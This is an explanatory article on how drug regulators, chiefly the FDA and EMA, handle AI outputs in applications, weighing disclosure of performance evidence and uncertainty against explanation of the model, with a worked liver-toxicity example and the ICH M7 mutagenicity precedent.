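# What AI-generated scientific and regulatory outputs should disclose: evidence and uncertainty, or a full explanation of the model

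## What a drug reviewer must judge, and what a legible AI output is

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a public agency has to agree that the medicine is safe enough, that it works and that the company can make it properly. The company runs the experiments, and the agency's scientists judge the medicine largely by reading the record. Part of that record now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Models propose molecules, predict which ones are toxic, help to analyse trials and draft the documents that describe them. The agency's scientists did not build these models but have to decide how far to rely on them. People disagree about how much a company should disclose so that the scientists can decide well.

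### The drug application

In the United States, the agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the record is a new drug application. Since 1938, every new drug has needed an approved application before going on sale, according to the FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. The sponsor is the company or person who submits the application and is responsible for its contents. A reviewer is a regulatory scientist who assesses it.

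The sponsor first tests a compound on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to give it to people. Reviewers consider whether that is reasonably safe and whether the planned studies will produce the data they will need later. Trials in people follow in three phases with growing numbers of participants, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The sponsor's application for approval includes the animal and human results, the drug's ingredients, its behaviour in the body, a proposed label and a description of the manufacturing process. Reviewers must decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, with benefits that outweigh the risks. They must also decide whether the label is appropriate and whether the manufacturing methods and controls preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and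 purity.

A team shares the review, and the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists who does what. Medical officers read the clinical studies and toxicologists read the animal studies. Statisticians check whether each trial followed its protocol and analysis plan, and run their own analyses. Clinical pharmacologists look at how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, while chemists, biologists and microbiologists look at the substance and the factory. The list includes no specialist in machine learning, though the team can consult other groups.

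Reviewers have six to ten months once they accept an application as complete, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, a public guide to the review. In that time, inspectors also visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official makes the final decision. The process is already designed so that reviewers can check a sponsor's claims rather than take its word for them. These checks suit trials, animal studies and factories, but it is less clear whether they suit an AI model.

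The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and the agency reports that such submissions are increasing rapidly. They span animal and laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. The agency is developing a risk-based framework for them.

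The consequences of a wrong AI output depend heavily on how it is used. If a model proposes a poor candidate molecule, the sponsor still has to make and test it, and the tests will probably expose the mistake. A wrong toxicity prediction can be harder to catch, because a sponsor may use it to decide which tests to run or to argue that a test is unnecessary, so the experiment that would have revealed the error may never happen. When a model helps to analyse a trial, for instance by measuring tumours on scans, its errors directly affect the results used to decide on approval. Language models may also draft text that describes the data, such as a study summary. A reviewer can check the summary against the study if the study is in the file and someone has time.

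### Four things a sponsor can open up

An output is legible when its presentation lets a qualified person who did not produce it judge whether to rely on it. (The word also has a wider use: Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), applies it to whole discoveries that people might be unable to understand.)

In an invented case, a sponsor wants to begin human trials of a new molecule, compound X. The sponsor's file includes the output of a model that predicts from a molecule's structure whether the drug will injure the liver. The model predicts that compound X will not, so the sponsor proposes lighter liver monitoring in the first trial. The prediction comes with a paragraph of chemical reasoning written by a language model.

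The sponsor could make four things legible. The first is the result, the claim that compound X will not injure the liver. To be legible, it must be stated precisely enough that a reviewer would know what would make it false. The second is the evidence for the result, mainly the model's performance on compounds whose effect on the liver is already known. The third is the reasoning text. The fourth is the model's internal computation, the arithmetic that turned a structure into a prediction. A model explanation is an account of how a model turned its input into its output. The most demanding kind, a full mechanistic explanation, gives that account in terms of the internal computation.

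A sponsor can supply any one of the four and withhold the rest, though people often ask for "transparency" as if it covered them all. A precise, well-presented result can lack any support, and a reader can't tell this from how it looks. Rathkopf notes in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) that AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist.

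A reviewer can likewise get evidence about a model without seeing inside it. Suppose the sponsor hands over the model as a sealed program and the reviewer runs it on 200 compounds with known outcomes. The reviewer learns how often the model errs on compounds of that sort, but not how it works. Conversely, if the sponsor published every number in the network, the reviewer could follow the whole calculation for compound X without learning how many dangerous compounds the model lets through. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, makes the same point about models used as scientific instruments, where an explanation of why a model gave a particular output may do little to show whether the measurement is valid for its purpose.

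Of the four, the reasoning text is the easiest to misinterpret, because it reads like an account of how the model got its answer. For compound X it cannot simply be that, because one program made the prediction and another wrote the paragraph. Even when a single language model writes both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning is a further output, and someone has to establish whether it describes what determined the answer. If the chemistry in the paragraph is sound, a toxicologist could still check it against the literature and use it as an independent argument about compound X, but this would not make the model any easier to understand.

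Sorted this way, a reviewer's possible questions about compound X look quite different from one another:

| What the sponsor opens up | What a reviewer could ask |
|---|---|
| The result | Does "will not injure" exclude only liver failure, or also a passing rise in liver enzymes? At what dose, over what period and in which patients? Is there a probability behind the verdict, and who chose the cut-off? Which tests does the sponsor want to drop because of it? |
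| The evidence | How many compounds with known outcomes did the sponsor test the model on, and were any of them in the training data? How many harmful compounds did it miss? Did any of the tested compounds resemble X? When the model gives a risk of 5 per cent, do about 5 per cent of such compounds turn out harmful? Did the sponsor try other models and leave out their answers? |
| The reasoning text | Is the chemistry right? Do the studies it cites exist, and do they support the point? Did the language model have any information about how the prediction came about? Would the prediction change if the stated reason were false? |
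| The internal computation | Which parts of the molecule raised or lowered the predicted risk? Does the network respond to chemistry that matters for the liver, or to an accident of the training data, such as which laboratory supplied a compound? Can anyone trace the steps between input and output? |

The sponsor may be unable to answer some of these questions. Žliobaitė observes that scientists often adopt such tools from method specialists elsewhere, without direct access to the training data or detailed knowledge of how the tools fail. A sponsor that licenses its liver model from a software firm is responsible for the model's prediction but may know little more than the reviewer about how it was produced.

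### How the drug works and how the model works

The word "mechanism" causes a second confusion, because it can refer to how a drug produces its effect in the body (its mechanism of action) or to how a model computes a prediction about the drug. Understanding one does not mean understanding the other. A simple scoring rule that adds up a compound's daily dose and its solubility in fat would be completely open to inspection, but it would not explain how the compound injures the liver. Biologists may also understand how a drug damages liver cells without knowing how a neural network came to flag it.

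Drug regulators have long accepted that a drug's biological mechanism may be unknown. This does not by itself bar approval, but the sponsor must disclose it. The labelling rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) has a subsection for the mechanism of action, and if the mechanism is unknown, the label must include a statement that it is unknown. The code has a similar provision for the labels of older drugs.

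Metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, is the usual example. Doctors began using it in the 1950s, and more than 150 million people now take it each year, according to *Controversial effects of metformin on human physiology and pathophysiology*. The FDA approved it on 29 December 1994, according to *From Current Therapeutics to Multitarget Ligands*, which also says that its precise mechanisms are still not fully understood.

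The explanation of how metformin works has changed several times. *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (2026) describes the changes. Before the 1990s, researchers thought that metformin mainly made tissues such as the intestine use more glucose. Better tracing methods then showed that it reduced the body's own production of glucose, and most researchers came to think that it acted mainly in the liver. They first proposed that it blocked complex I, part of the machinery by which cells produce energy, inside liver cells. But this takes concentrations that ordinary doses reach only in the intestine, so some researchers looked for other targets in the liver. Others doubted that the liver was central, because metformin did not lower glucose production in people with prediabetes or with recent or well-controlled diabetes. The 2026 study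 again attributes the drug's effect mainly to blocking complex I, but in the lining of the intestine.

None of these revisions changed the finding that metformin lowers blood glucose, because that finding rested on measurements in patients. People often cite metformin in arguments about opaque models for this reason, but they sometimes conclude too much from it. It shows that a regulator can accept a measured effect without an explanation of it. Compound X comes with a prediction and, so far, no measurement of what it does to a human liver. The model's closest equivalent to metformin's trials is its record on other compounds, and applying that record to a new compound requires a further inference. Such inferences can fail even among close chemical relatives. Phenformin and buformin, which belong to the same family as metformin, left the market because of a high incidence of lactic acidosis,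 a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

### Evidence, or a claim that still needs evidence

A reviewer must judge whether the prediction about compound X is evidence that the drug is safe for the liver, or only a hypothesis for which the sponsor must now find evidence. In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Finn ask the same question about archaeology. They imagine a system that has learned from scans of ancient pottery and accurately reconstructs broken pots whose full shape is known. It then fills in the missing part of a pot that nobody has seen whole. Archaeologists could treat the reconstruction as a hypothesis to investigate, or as evidence from which to draw conclusions, for example about trade. Khosrowi and Finn confine their argument to the historical sciences, but in the preprint they name drug discovery as a field to which the question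 may extend.

The sceptical answer comes from an older debate about computer simulation. A simulation works out the consequences of assumptions that scientists already hold, so its results look like predictions that still need testing. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, replies that such results can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. For example, if a highly reliable pathologist tells a patient that a liver tumour is benign, the statement is good evidence for the patient, as a proxy for slides the patient has not seen and could not read. On this account, the prediction about compound X is a proxy for the liver records of earlier compounds from which the model learned.

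Khosrowi and Finn accept that much as a minimum and explore a bolder claim. A generative system may pick out patterns that no person has described, and its output would then be new evidence to anyone who could not draw the same inference from the same data. They call this synthetic evidence. One objection is that the information was already in the training data. Their answer depends on the contested view that a pattern exists only once someone or something represents the data in a way that brings it out. A regulator does not need to settle that dispute. With higher-order evidence, a reviewer might bypass the output and read the underlying records. Reading them would not lead the reviewer to the same conclusion if the evidence is synthetic, so far more depends on the model's reliability.

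Suppose that of 1,000 compounds broadly like X, 100 would injure the liver. Model A clears 810 of the 900 harmless compounds and 20 of the 100 harmful ones, so the risk for a compound it clears falls from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent (20 in 830). Model B also clears 830 compounds, but its verdicts are unrelated to harm. It clears 747 of the harmless compounds and 83 of the harmful ones, so the risk for a compound it clears is still 10 per cent. Both models return the same sentence about compound X, but that sentence is evidence about X's risk only when it comes from model A.

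Parker considers two accounts of evidence, and the second bears directly on disclosure. On the first, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it is a good indication that the hypothesis is true, whether or not anybody realises it. On the second, which follows the usual Bayesian treatment of probability, a fact is evidence for a particular person if learning it should make that person more confident in the hypothesis, given what they already know. Model A's verdict should therefore raise the confidence of a reviewer who has good grounds to think A is reliable. A reviewer who has only the verdict cannot tell A from B, and so has no reason to become more or less confident.

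What a sponsor should disclose depends on how it uses the output. If it treats the prediction as a hypothesis and still runs the full set of liver tests, the reviewer can judge the tests and largely ignore the model. If it wants the prediction to replace a test or reduce testing, the prediction has to serve as evidence, and the reviewer needs information showing that the model is reliable for compounds like this one. Khosrowi and Finn treat the difference between hypothesis and evidence as one of degree, depending on how much support a claim already has. That suits regulators well enough, because a modest reduction in monitoring needs less support than the removal of an animal study.

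The difficulty is with "compounds like this one," because a model's reliability can depend on the cases it is applied to. Parker notes that a forecasting system may be reliable for next-day temperatures at Heathrow and much less so across all the major airports of Europe. Likewise, a liver model could be excellent on familiar chemistry and poor on the new structure in front of the reviewer. A new drug is often a new setting for a model, and Rathkopf, who writes about models that generate whole structures rather than single verdicts, worries that trust based on past performance alone is precarious in new settings.

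There are two main views of what the sponsor should then disclose. On the evidence view, the sponsor should give the reviewer evidence of how well the model performs on the specific question and an honest statement of how uncertain its output is, but need not explain the model's inner workings. Peters (2024) suggests in *Living with Uncertainty* that requiring full transparency before trusting AI in science may be asking too much. On the explanation view, the sponsor should provide the same evidence and also explain the model, because a reviewer should know how the model reached its result before relying on it.

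## What medicines regulators now ask to see

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, adopted a paper on AI in September 2024, and the FDA published draft guidance four months later. Both agencies want evidence that a model works for the sponsor's intended purpose. The FDA's draft comes close to the evidence view, while the EMA prefers models that people can understand and expects a sponsor to justify using any other kind.

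### How the FDA rates the risk of a model

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It is advisory, so a sponsor may take any other approach that satisfies the law. The agency aims for credibility, which it defines as trust in a model's performance for a particular use. It counts any evidence that supports this trust as credibility evidence.

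The draft does not cover drug discovery, so a sponsor that found compound X with a model would have nothing to account for at that stage. Nor does it cover AI that only saves labour, such as a language model that drafts a submission, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It does cover toxicity prediction, and the FDA's examples of relevant uses start with models that reduce the number of animal studies. (Older, separate rules already let sponsors rely on computer predictions of whether an impurity damages DNA.)

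The FDA sets out seven steps. The sponsor defines the question, defines the model's role, rates the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, reports the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

In step 1, the sponsor defines the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help settle. In step 2, the sponsor defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question, and must also state whether other evidence, such as animal or clinical studies, will be used to answer it.

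In step 3 the sponsor rates the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The rating combines model influence and decision consequence, and rises with either. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm would be if the decision were wrong. The sponsor rates the consequence as though no model were involved, because a wrong decision does the same damage whatever led to it. The FDA gives no formula and leaves the ratings to its own and the sponsor's expert judgement.

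The FDA illustrates these steps with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours of monitoring after dosing. Those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. For a new study, the sponsor proposes using a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and sending low-risk participants home after dosing. The question of interest is which participants don't need inpatient monitoring. The model alone decides this, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly, so the consequence is also high, which makes the model risk high.

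Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials. Its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. If a vial holds too little, staff may be unable to draw out the labelled amount, or may pool several vials to make one dose, and either can lead to a medication error. The FDA again rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials, independently of the model, before releasing a batch. This makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

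The two cases therefore differ in risk only because of the other evidence. The sponsor of Drug A could lower its risk rating without changing the model, for instance by also requiring a clear blood test before any patient goes home.

The same reasoning applies to compound X. The question of interest is whether participants in the first trial can safely have lighter liver monitoring. An undetected liver injury can be serious, so the consequence is probably high. If the sponsor also has animal studies in which the liver stayed healthy, the model is one piece of evidence among several. If the sponsor used the prediction to skip those studies, the model's influence and the model risk would both rise, even though the model and its output would be the same. The FDA notes that some risk-management methods also consider how easy the harm is to detect. That would raise the rating for compound X further,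 since lighter monitoring makes an injury harder to notice.

### What the sponsor has to document

The sponsor makes most of its disclosures in step 4, when it writes a credibility assessment plan. The FDA may ask for very little if the model is low-risk, or for everything in the table and more if it is high-risk.

| Subject | What the sponsor describes |
|---|---|
| The model | Its inputs, outputs and architecture; the features it uses and how the developers selected them; its parameters; the reason for choosing this approach |
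| Development data | Where the data came from and why the sponsor chose them; how people processed and labelled them; which data served for training and which for tuning; why they are relevant and reliable for this use |
| Training | The learning method; steps to stop the model from fitting accidents of the data; any pre-trained model and the data behind it |
| Test data | How the sponsor kept them independent of the development data; a justification for any overlap; how good the reference method is that supplied the right answers; how well the data match the conditions of use |
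| Performance | Agreement between predictions and observations; measures such as sensitivity and specificity, all with confidence intervals; the joint performance of person and model where a person takes part in the decision |
| Uncertainty | How the sponsor estimated the uncertainty and confidence level of the predictions, with any measures of either |
| Limitations | Weaknesses of the approach, including potential biases |

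The request for confidence intervals matters more than its place in a long list suggests, because a percentage alone doesn't show a reviewer how uncertain it is. Suppose the liver model's developers tested it on 20 compounds known to injure the liver, and it caught 18. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful compounds it catches, is 90 per cent. But with so few compounds, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the model could miss nearly a third of harmful compounds. If it had caught 180 out of 200, its sensitivity would still be 90 per cent, but the interval would be about 85 to 94 per cent.

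These intervals describe the model's average performance, but a reviewer also needs to know how uncertain the prediction for compound X is. The FDA separately asks how the sponsor estimated the uncertainty of the predictions, and suggests repeating the work to see how much the output varies. It is less specific about calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The draft uses "calibration" to mean a fine adjustment of a trained model's output. A sponsor could present its stated probabilities alongside the observed outcomes under the general request for agreement between prediction and observation, but the FDA does not explicitly ask for this.

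The agency wants the model tested on data that were not used to develop it. A sponsor might take them from a different clinical trial, health system or product batch. The data must also suit the context of use, because a model developed on historical data may perform worse on later cases. For compound X, this is again the difficulty of "compounds like this one", because an independent test set may contain no molecule that resembles X.

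The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and, in step 6, writes a report with the results and any departures from the plan. Depending on what the sponsor and the FDA agree, the report may go to reviewers as part of the submission, or the sponsor may keep it and produce it on request, for example during an inspection. The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early.

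If the sponsor or the FDA finds in step 7 that the evidence is too weak for the risk, the sponsor can bring in other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If these fail, it must revise the context of use or give it up. The list does not include explaining the model better, though a sponsor that changed its approach could pick a simpler one.

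The plan may need repeating if the model changes. Most models that support a drug application produce their results once, from a fixed version, but a model that inspects vials may run for years while the factory changes. The FDA wants continuing performance checks on such models and a plan for when to retest them.

### Methods rather than reasons

The FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. In response, it asks for "methodological transparency", such as a description in the submission of how the developers built the model. For Drug A, reviewers would learn which laboratory values the model uses, how it was trained and how often it wrongly classifies someone as low-risk. The sponsor would not have to give a reason for sending any particular participant home.

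The draft requests "an explanation of each model used", and the items listed under that phrase are the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters. The FDA counts a neural network's weights among the parameters. These items describe what the model consists of, and a reviewer could have all of them and still be unable to say why the model cleared a given molecule.

FDA officials have disagreed about how much this matters. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*, officials from the agency's drug and biologics centres said that models nobody can fully explain could be acceptable, though transparency was important. Hilary Marston, speaking as the FDA's chief medical officer, was more wary and thought a black box could be a problem for reviewers, who like to redo the analyses in an application.

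Explaining the model would address only part of Marston's practical worry. To redo an analysis, a reviewer needs the data and a working copy of the exact model, but does not need to know why the network responds as it does. The reviewer can then leave out a trial site or change how the analysis handles missing values. A working copy is harder to get when the sponsor licenses a model and uses it over the internet, because the supplier may have changed or withdrawn it by the time of the review. And if a rerun gives a surprising result, a working copy alone may not show whether the cause lies in the patients or in the model.

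### Still a draft in December 2026

The FDA has not finalised the guidance, according to its page on AI in drug development and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency's drug centre added another guidance document to its plans for the year, on assuring the quality of AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre does not have to follow those plans.

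Staff changes have made the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left by late July. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft names as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

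Newer American documents may refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and the FDA (2026) has done so in new documents since 16 November. The new terms cover the same technologies. Existing guidance stands as written, and the order creates no new duties for sponsors.

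### The EMA's preference for transparent models

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers more than the FDA's draft and begins with drug discovery. If a poor model would only waste the developer's time and money, the EMA regards its regulatory impact as low. If the model's results become part of the evidence under review, the sponsor should follow the principles for non-clinical work, such as laboratory and animal studies. A company that uses a model to pick compound X and then fully tests the compound would have little to explain. If it cites the model's output as evidence of safety in its application, those principles apply to the model, even though it began as a discovery tool.

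The EMA also addresses language models that draft or translate a medicine's product information. It warns that their text can be plausible but wrong, and expects people to supervise the models closely and check the text for errors before submitting it.

The EMA uses the terms "high patient risk" for systems that affect patient safety and "high regulatory impact" for those that substantially affect a regulator's decision, rather than referring to a single model risk. Safety modelling that informs the design of a first trial in people, as in the case of compound X, falls into the stricter group. If a model in a clinical trial carries high risk or impact and the EMA has not already endorsed it for that use, the agency may ask for the full architecture, the development logs, the training data and a description of how the sponsor processed the data.

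Its main statement on explanation is short. The EMA prefers transparent models and gives procedural fairness, accountability and the prevention of bias as its reasons. It accepts, however, that several of the best-performing designs give little insight into what goes on inside them. A sponsor may therefore use an opaque model on certain conditions:

- The sponsor must substantiate that interpretable models, ones simple enough for a person to follow, are unsatisfactory in performance or robustness.
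- There must be a general rationale for using the model, with details of its architecture, tuning and training and the results of validation and testing.
- The sponsor needs a plan, fixed in advance, for monitoring the model and managing the risks that come from its opacity.
- Whenever possible, the sponsor should also supply the results of explanation methods, both for the model as a whole and for individual outputs.

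The EMA recommends that sponsors discuss such models with it in detail, either through scientific advice or through qualification, in which the agency gives an opinion on a new method for a stated use.

The EMA names SHAP and LIME as explanation methods. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the liver model gives an average risk of 10 per cent across many compounds and 4 per cent for compound X. SHAP might attribute a 5-point reduction to low solubility in fat, a 2-point reduction to a low dose, and a 1-point increase to a ring in the molecule, which together account for the difference. LIME makes slight variations on compound X, runs them through the opaque model, and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. For models that analyse images, the EMA suggests maps that highlight the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, so that people can check whether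 the model used the relevant ones. All of these are post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after the model has made its prediction. The EMA's glossary describes explainability as "often indirect", so even the agency's fullest request is for much less than a full mechanistic explanation.

Testing is stricter for opaque models too. If a model performs poorly on a test set, the sponsor can't use the same set to test an improved version. Information can also leak unintentionally from test data into development. The same patients may appear in two databases, a company's trials may share features that reveal where a record came from, or the developers may already know the results of the big studies. For this reason the EMA wants models with high risk or impact to be tested on newly acquired data that represent the future use, particularly non-transparent models in late-stage clinical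 development. In late-stage trials, the sponsor must also freeze the model before anyone learns which patients received the drug.

The agency is particular about how sponsors measure performance as well. When one outcome is rare, simple accuracy can mislead, so the EMA prefers measures that such imbalance does not distort and mentions the Matthews correlation coefficient. With TP for harmful compounds flagged, TN for harmless ones cleared, FP for harmless ones flagged and FN for harmful ones cleared, the formula is:

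MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews coefficient is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to harm. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 compounds are harmful. A program that clears every compound is right 900 times, more than the useful model A, which is right 890 times. On the Matthews coefficient, however, model A scores about 0.56 and the uninformative model B scores exactly 0. The program that clears everything also scores 0, by convention, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

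The EMA has in effect taken a position between the evidence view and the explanation view. It will accept an opaque model based on its record, but only after the sponsor has shown that a transparent one would be inadequate. In practice, the sponsor has to build or find an interpretable alternative and test it, so that the reviewer can see what the opaque model adds.

Much then depends on what counts as "unsatisfactory", which the EMA does not define. Suppose an interpretable model catches 84 of 100 harmful compounds and a neural network catches 88. On a strict reading, if 84 is good enough for the intended use, the sponsor has no case for the network, even though it would catch four more. If a reviewer instead treats the interpretable model as unsatisfactory whenever it catches fewer compounds than the network, nearly every opaque model with a small lead will pass. The EMA's reasons for preferring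 transparency don't settle which reading is right. Fairness and accountability may be worth some loss of accuracy, but nobody has said how much.

When a sponsor uses another firm's model in a high-risk or high-impact setting, the EMA also expects the maker to have supplied the details of the model's development through qualification. A sponsor that licensed its liver model could not leave the reviewer without those details just because it did not know them.

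### The joint principles of January 2026

The two agencies have since agreed on ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs, which they released on 14 January 2026 (FDA, 2026). The principles are general statements that fill a page or two, and two of them mention explanation. Under Principle 7 of the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), developers should use suitable data and follow good design practice, "considering interpretability, explainability, and predictive performance". Principle 10 calls for plain-language information, for patients among others, about a model's context of use, performance, limitations, underlying data and updates, and its "interpretability or explainability".

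This goes slightly further than the FDA's own draft, but it doesn't commit either agency to much. A developer can consider interpretability and then decide against it. The principles don't rank the three qualities in principle 7 or cover conflicts between them, and the "or" in principle 10 leaves open whether a post hoc explanation is enough when nobody can follow the model itself. The agencies describe the list as a foundation for later standards. They were also working on a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they expected to publish by the end of 2026, according to the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting in June.

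### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, but its stricter parts do not cover most medicines development. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts AI built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which includes many models that propose or screen molecules. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which must, among other things, be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The Act does not list developing a medicine as a high-risk use, though the duties can apply to software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that helps doctors choose a dose.

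An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed those duties until either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. At the June meeting, European Commission officials committed to working out what the amendment means for medicines.

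More specific rules may come from the European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. One article would have the EMA write guidance on AI for the whole life of a medicine. The agency is already preparing documents on AI in clinical development and in monitoring drugs after approval. The EMA and its partners were still discussing whether to write guidance for non-clinical work, which includes predictions about compound X's liver toxicity.

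### Explanation on the factory floor

European regulators come closest to requiring explanations in manufacturing. *Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. EMA inspectors developed it with the international Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), and the Commission opened a public consultation on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. The draft applies to AI in critical uses, where an error would directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity.

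During testing, the manufacturer should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone must then review these features to check that they are relevant before the manufacturer approves the test results. If Drug B's vials were filled in Europe, a heat map might show that the model correctly used the surface of the liquid to measure the fill level. Or it might show that the model was responding to the position of the label, which happened to differ between the good and bad vials in the test. The test score alone would not reveal this, and the model would start to fail as soon as the labels moved. The FDA's draft has no equivalent step for this model.

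A separate provision in the PIC/S draft covers confidence scores. Where applicable, the system should log a score for each prediction during testing, and the manufacturer should set a threshold so that the model decides only when suitable. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark the case as "undecided". A person could then measure the doubtful vial. Neither provision substitutes for performance testing, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces.

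The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, where it allows only models that no longer learn once in use and always give the same output for the same input. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that language models could hardly meet the other requirements anyway. Manufacturers don't know what text the models were trained on, so they can't prove that the test data are new to the model. The explanations that language models generate are rationales after the fact, and the models' probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

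The ban may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft was under revision. Some respondents favoured allowing generative AI in manufacturing. The EMA was still considering how to address their comments, according to *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, its page on an expert meeting on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In June, the agency expected to publish the annex in early 2027.

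## A precedent: accepting computer predictions of DNA damage

Ten years before the EMA adopted its paper on AI, drug regulators agreed to accept a computer prediction in place of a laboratory test on one narrow question, whether an impurity in a medicine causes mutations. The agreement is ICH M7, a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies settle common technical requirements. ICH M7 was the first international guideline to let a prediction from chemical structure replace an experiment in judging a risk to human health, as Honma (2020) notes in *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. Reviewers have therefore had more than a decade of practice with such predictions, and they expect more than a performance score but much less than a full account of the model.

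### The Ames test and the models that predict it

Making a drug requires reactive chemicals, and traces of them and their by-products remain in the finished medicine. Some of these impurities react with DNA and cause mutations, which can lead to cancer. Many poisons are harmless below a certain dose, but Honma explains that toxicologists cannot set such a threshold for a mutagen, because a single mutation may be enough to produce a cancerous cell. Even traces therefore matter, but they are hard to test because a drug may contain many impurities, some are unstable, and chemists often can't isolate enough of one for an experiment.

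The standard experiment is the Ames test, which uses strains of bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them from growing in restricted conditions. If a chemical causes mutations, some of the bacteria lose the defect and form colonies. Laboratories generally call the result positive when the chemical at least doubles the number of colonies. A full test covers five strains, each with and without liver extract, because some chemicals cause mutations only after the liver has altered them. It costs more than $10,000 per compound, according to Umansky, Woods and colleagues (2026) in *AmesNet*.

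Chemists can often guess the result from a molecule's structure. In the 1960s James and Elisabeth Miller proposed that many carcinogens are electrophiles or become electrophiles in the body. Electrophiles bond readily with electron-rich molecules such as DNA. John Ashby later studied 222 chemicals and found 18 molecular fragments closely associated with cancer in rodents. Toxicologists call such fragments structural alerts. A structure-activity model, or (Q)SAR, makes the prediction by computer. Rule-based models search a molecule for alerts listed by experts and account for known exceptions. Statistical models use machine learning to find patterns in thousands of past Ames results.

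### What the sponsor does with two predictions

The FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023) is the American text of the guideline. The sponsor first searches databases and the literature for test results on the impurity. A known mutagen goes into class 1 or class 2, depending on whether it is also known to cause cancer, and the sponsor must limit it. If there are no results, the sponsor runs one rule-based and one statistical model.

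| What the models return | What follows |
|---|---|
| Neither finds a concern | Class 5: the sponsor treats the impurity as non-mutagenic and need not test it |
| One or both flag the impurity | Class 3: the sponsor keeps it below the limit for mutagens or runs an Ames test, unless an expert gives good reasons to set the flag aside |
| The drug itself has the same alert and tested negative | Class 4: the sponsor treats the impurity as non-mutagenic |
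| One model cannot give an answer | An expert must look further before the sponsor can choose class 5 |

The result of a properly conducted Ames test takes precedence over the models' predictions. Before a class is assigned, a toxicologist carries out an expert review, which means examining the predictions, adding other knowledge and writing down a rationale for the conclusion.

The default limit for a mutagenic impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day for a drug that people take for more than ten years. Toxicologists derived it from animal data on carcinogens by assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. The FDA text illustrates the method with ethylene oxide, which has enough data for its own limit. A daily dose of 21.3 milligrams per kilogram causes tumours in half of rats. Dividing that dose by 50,000 lowers the risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100,000, and multiplying by a body weight of 50 kilograms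 gives a limit of 21.3 micrograms a day. The FDA calls the risk figure highly hypothetical and expects the true risk to be much lower. Shorter treatments have higher limits, up to 120 micrograms a day for less than a month. A few very potent families, including the N-nitroso compounds, need stricter limits, set case by case.

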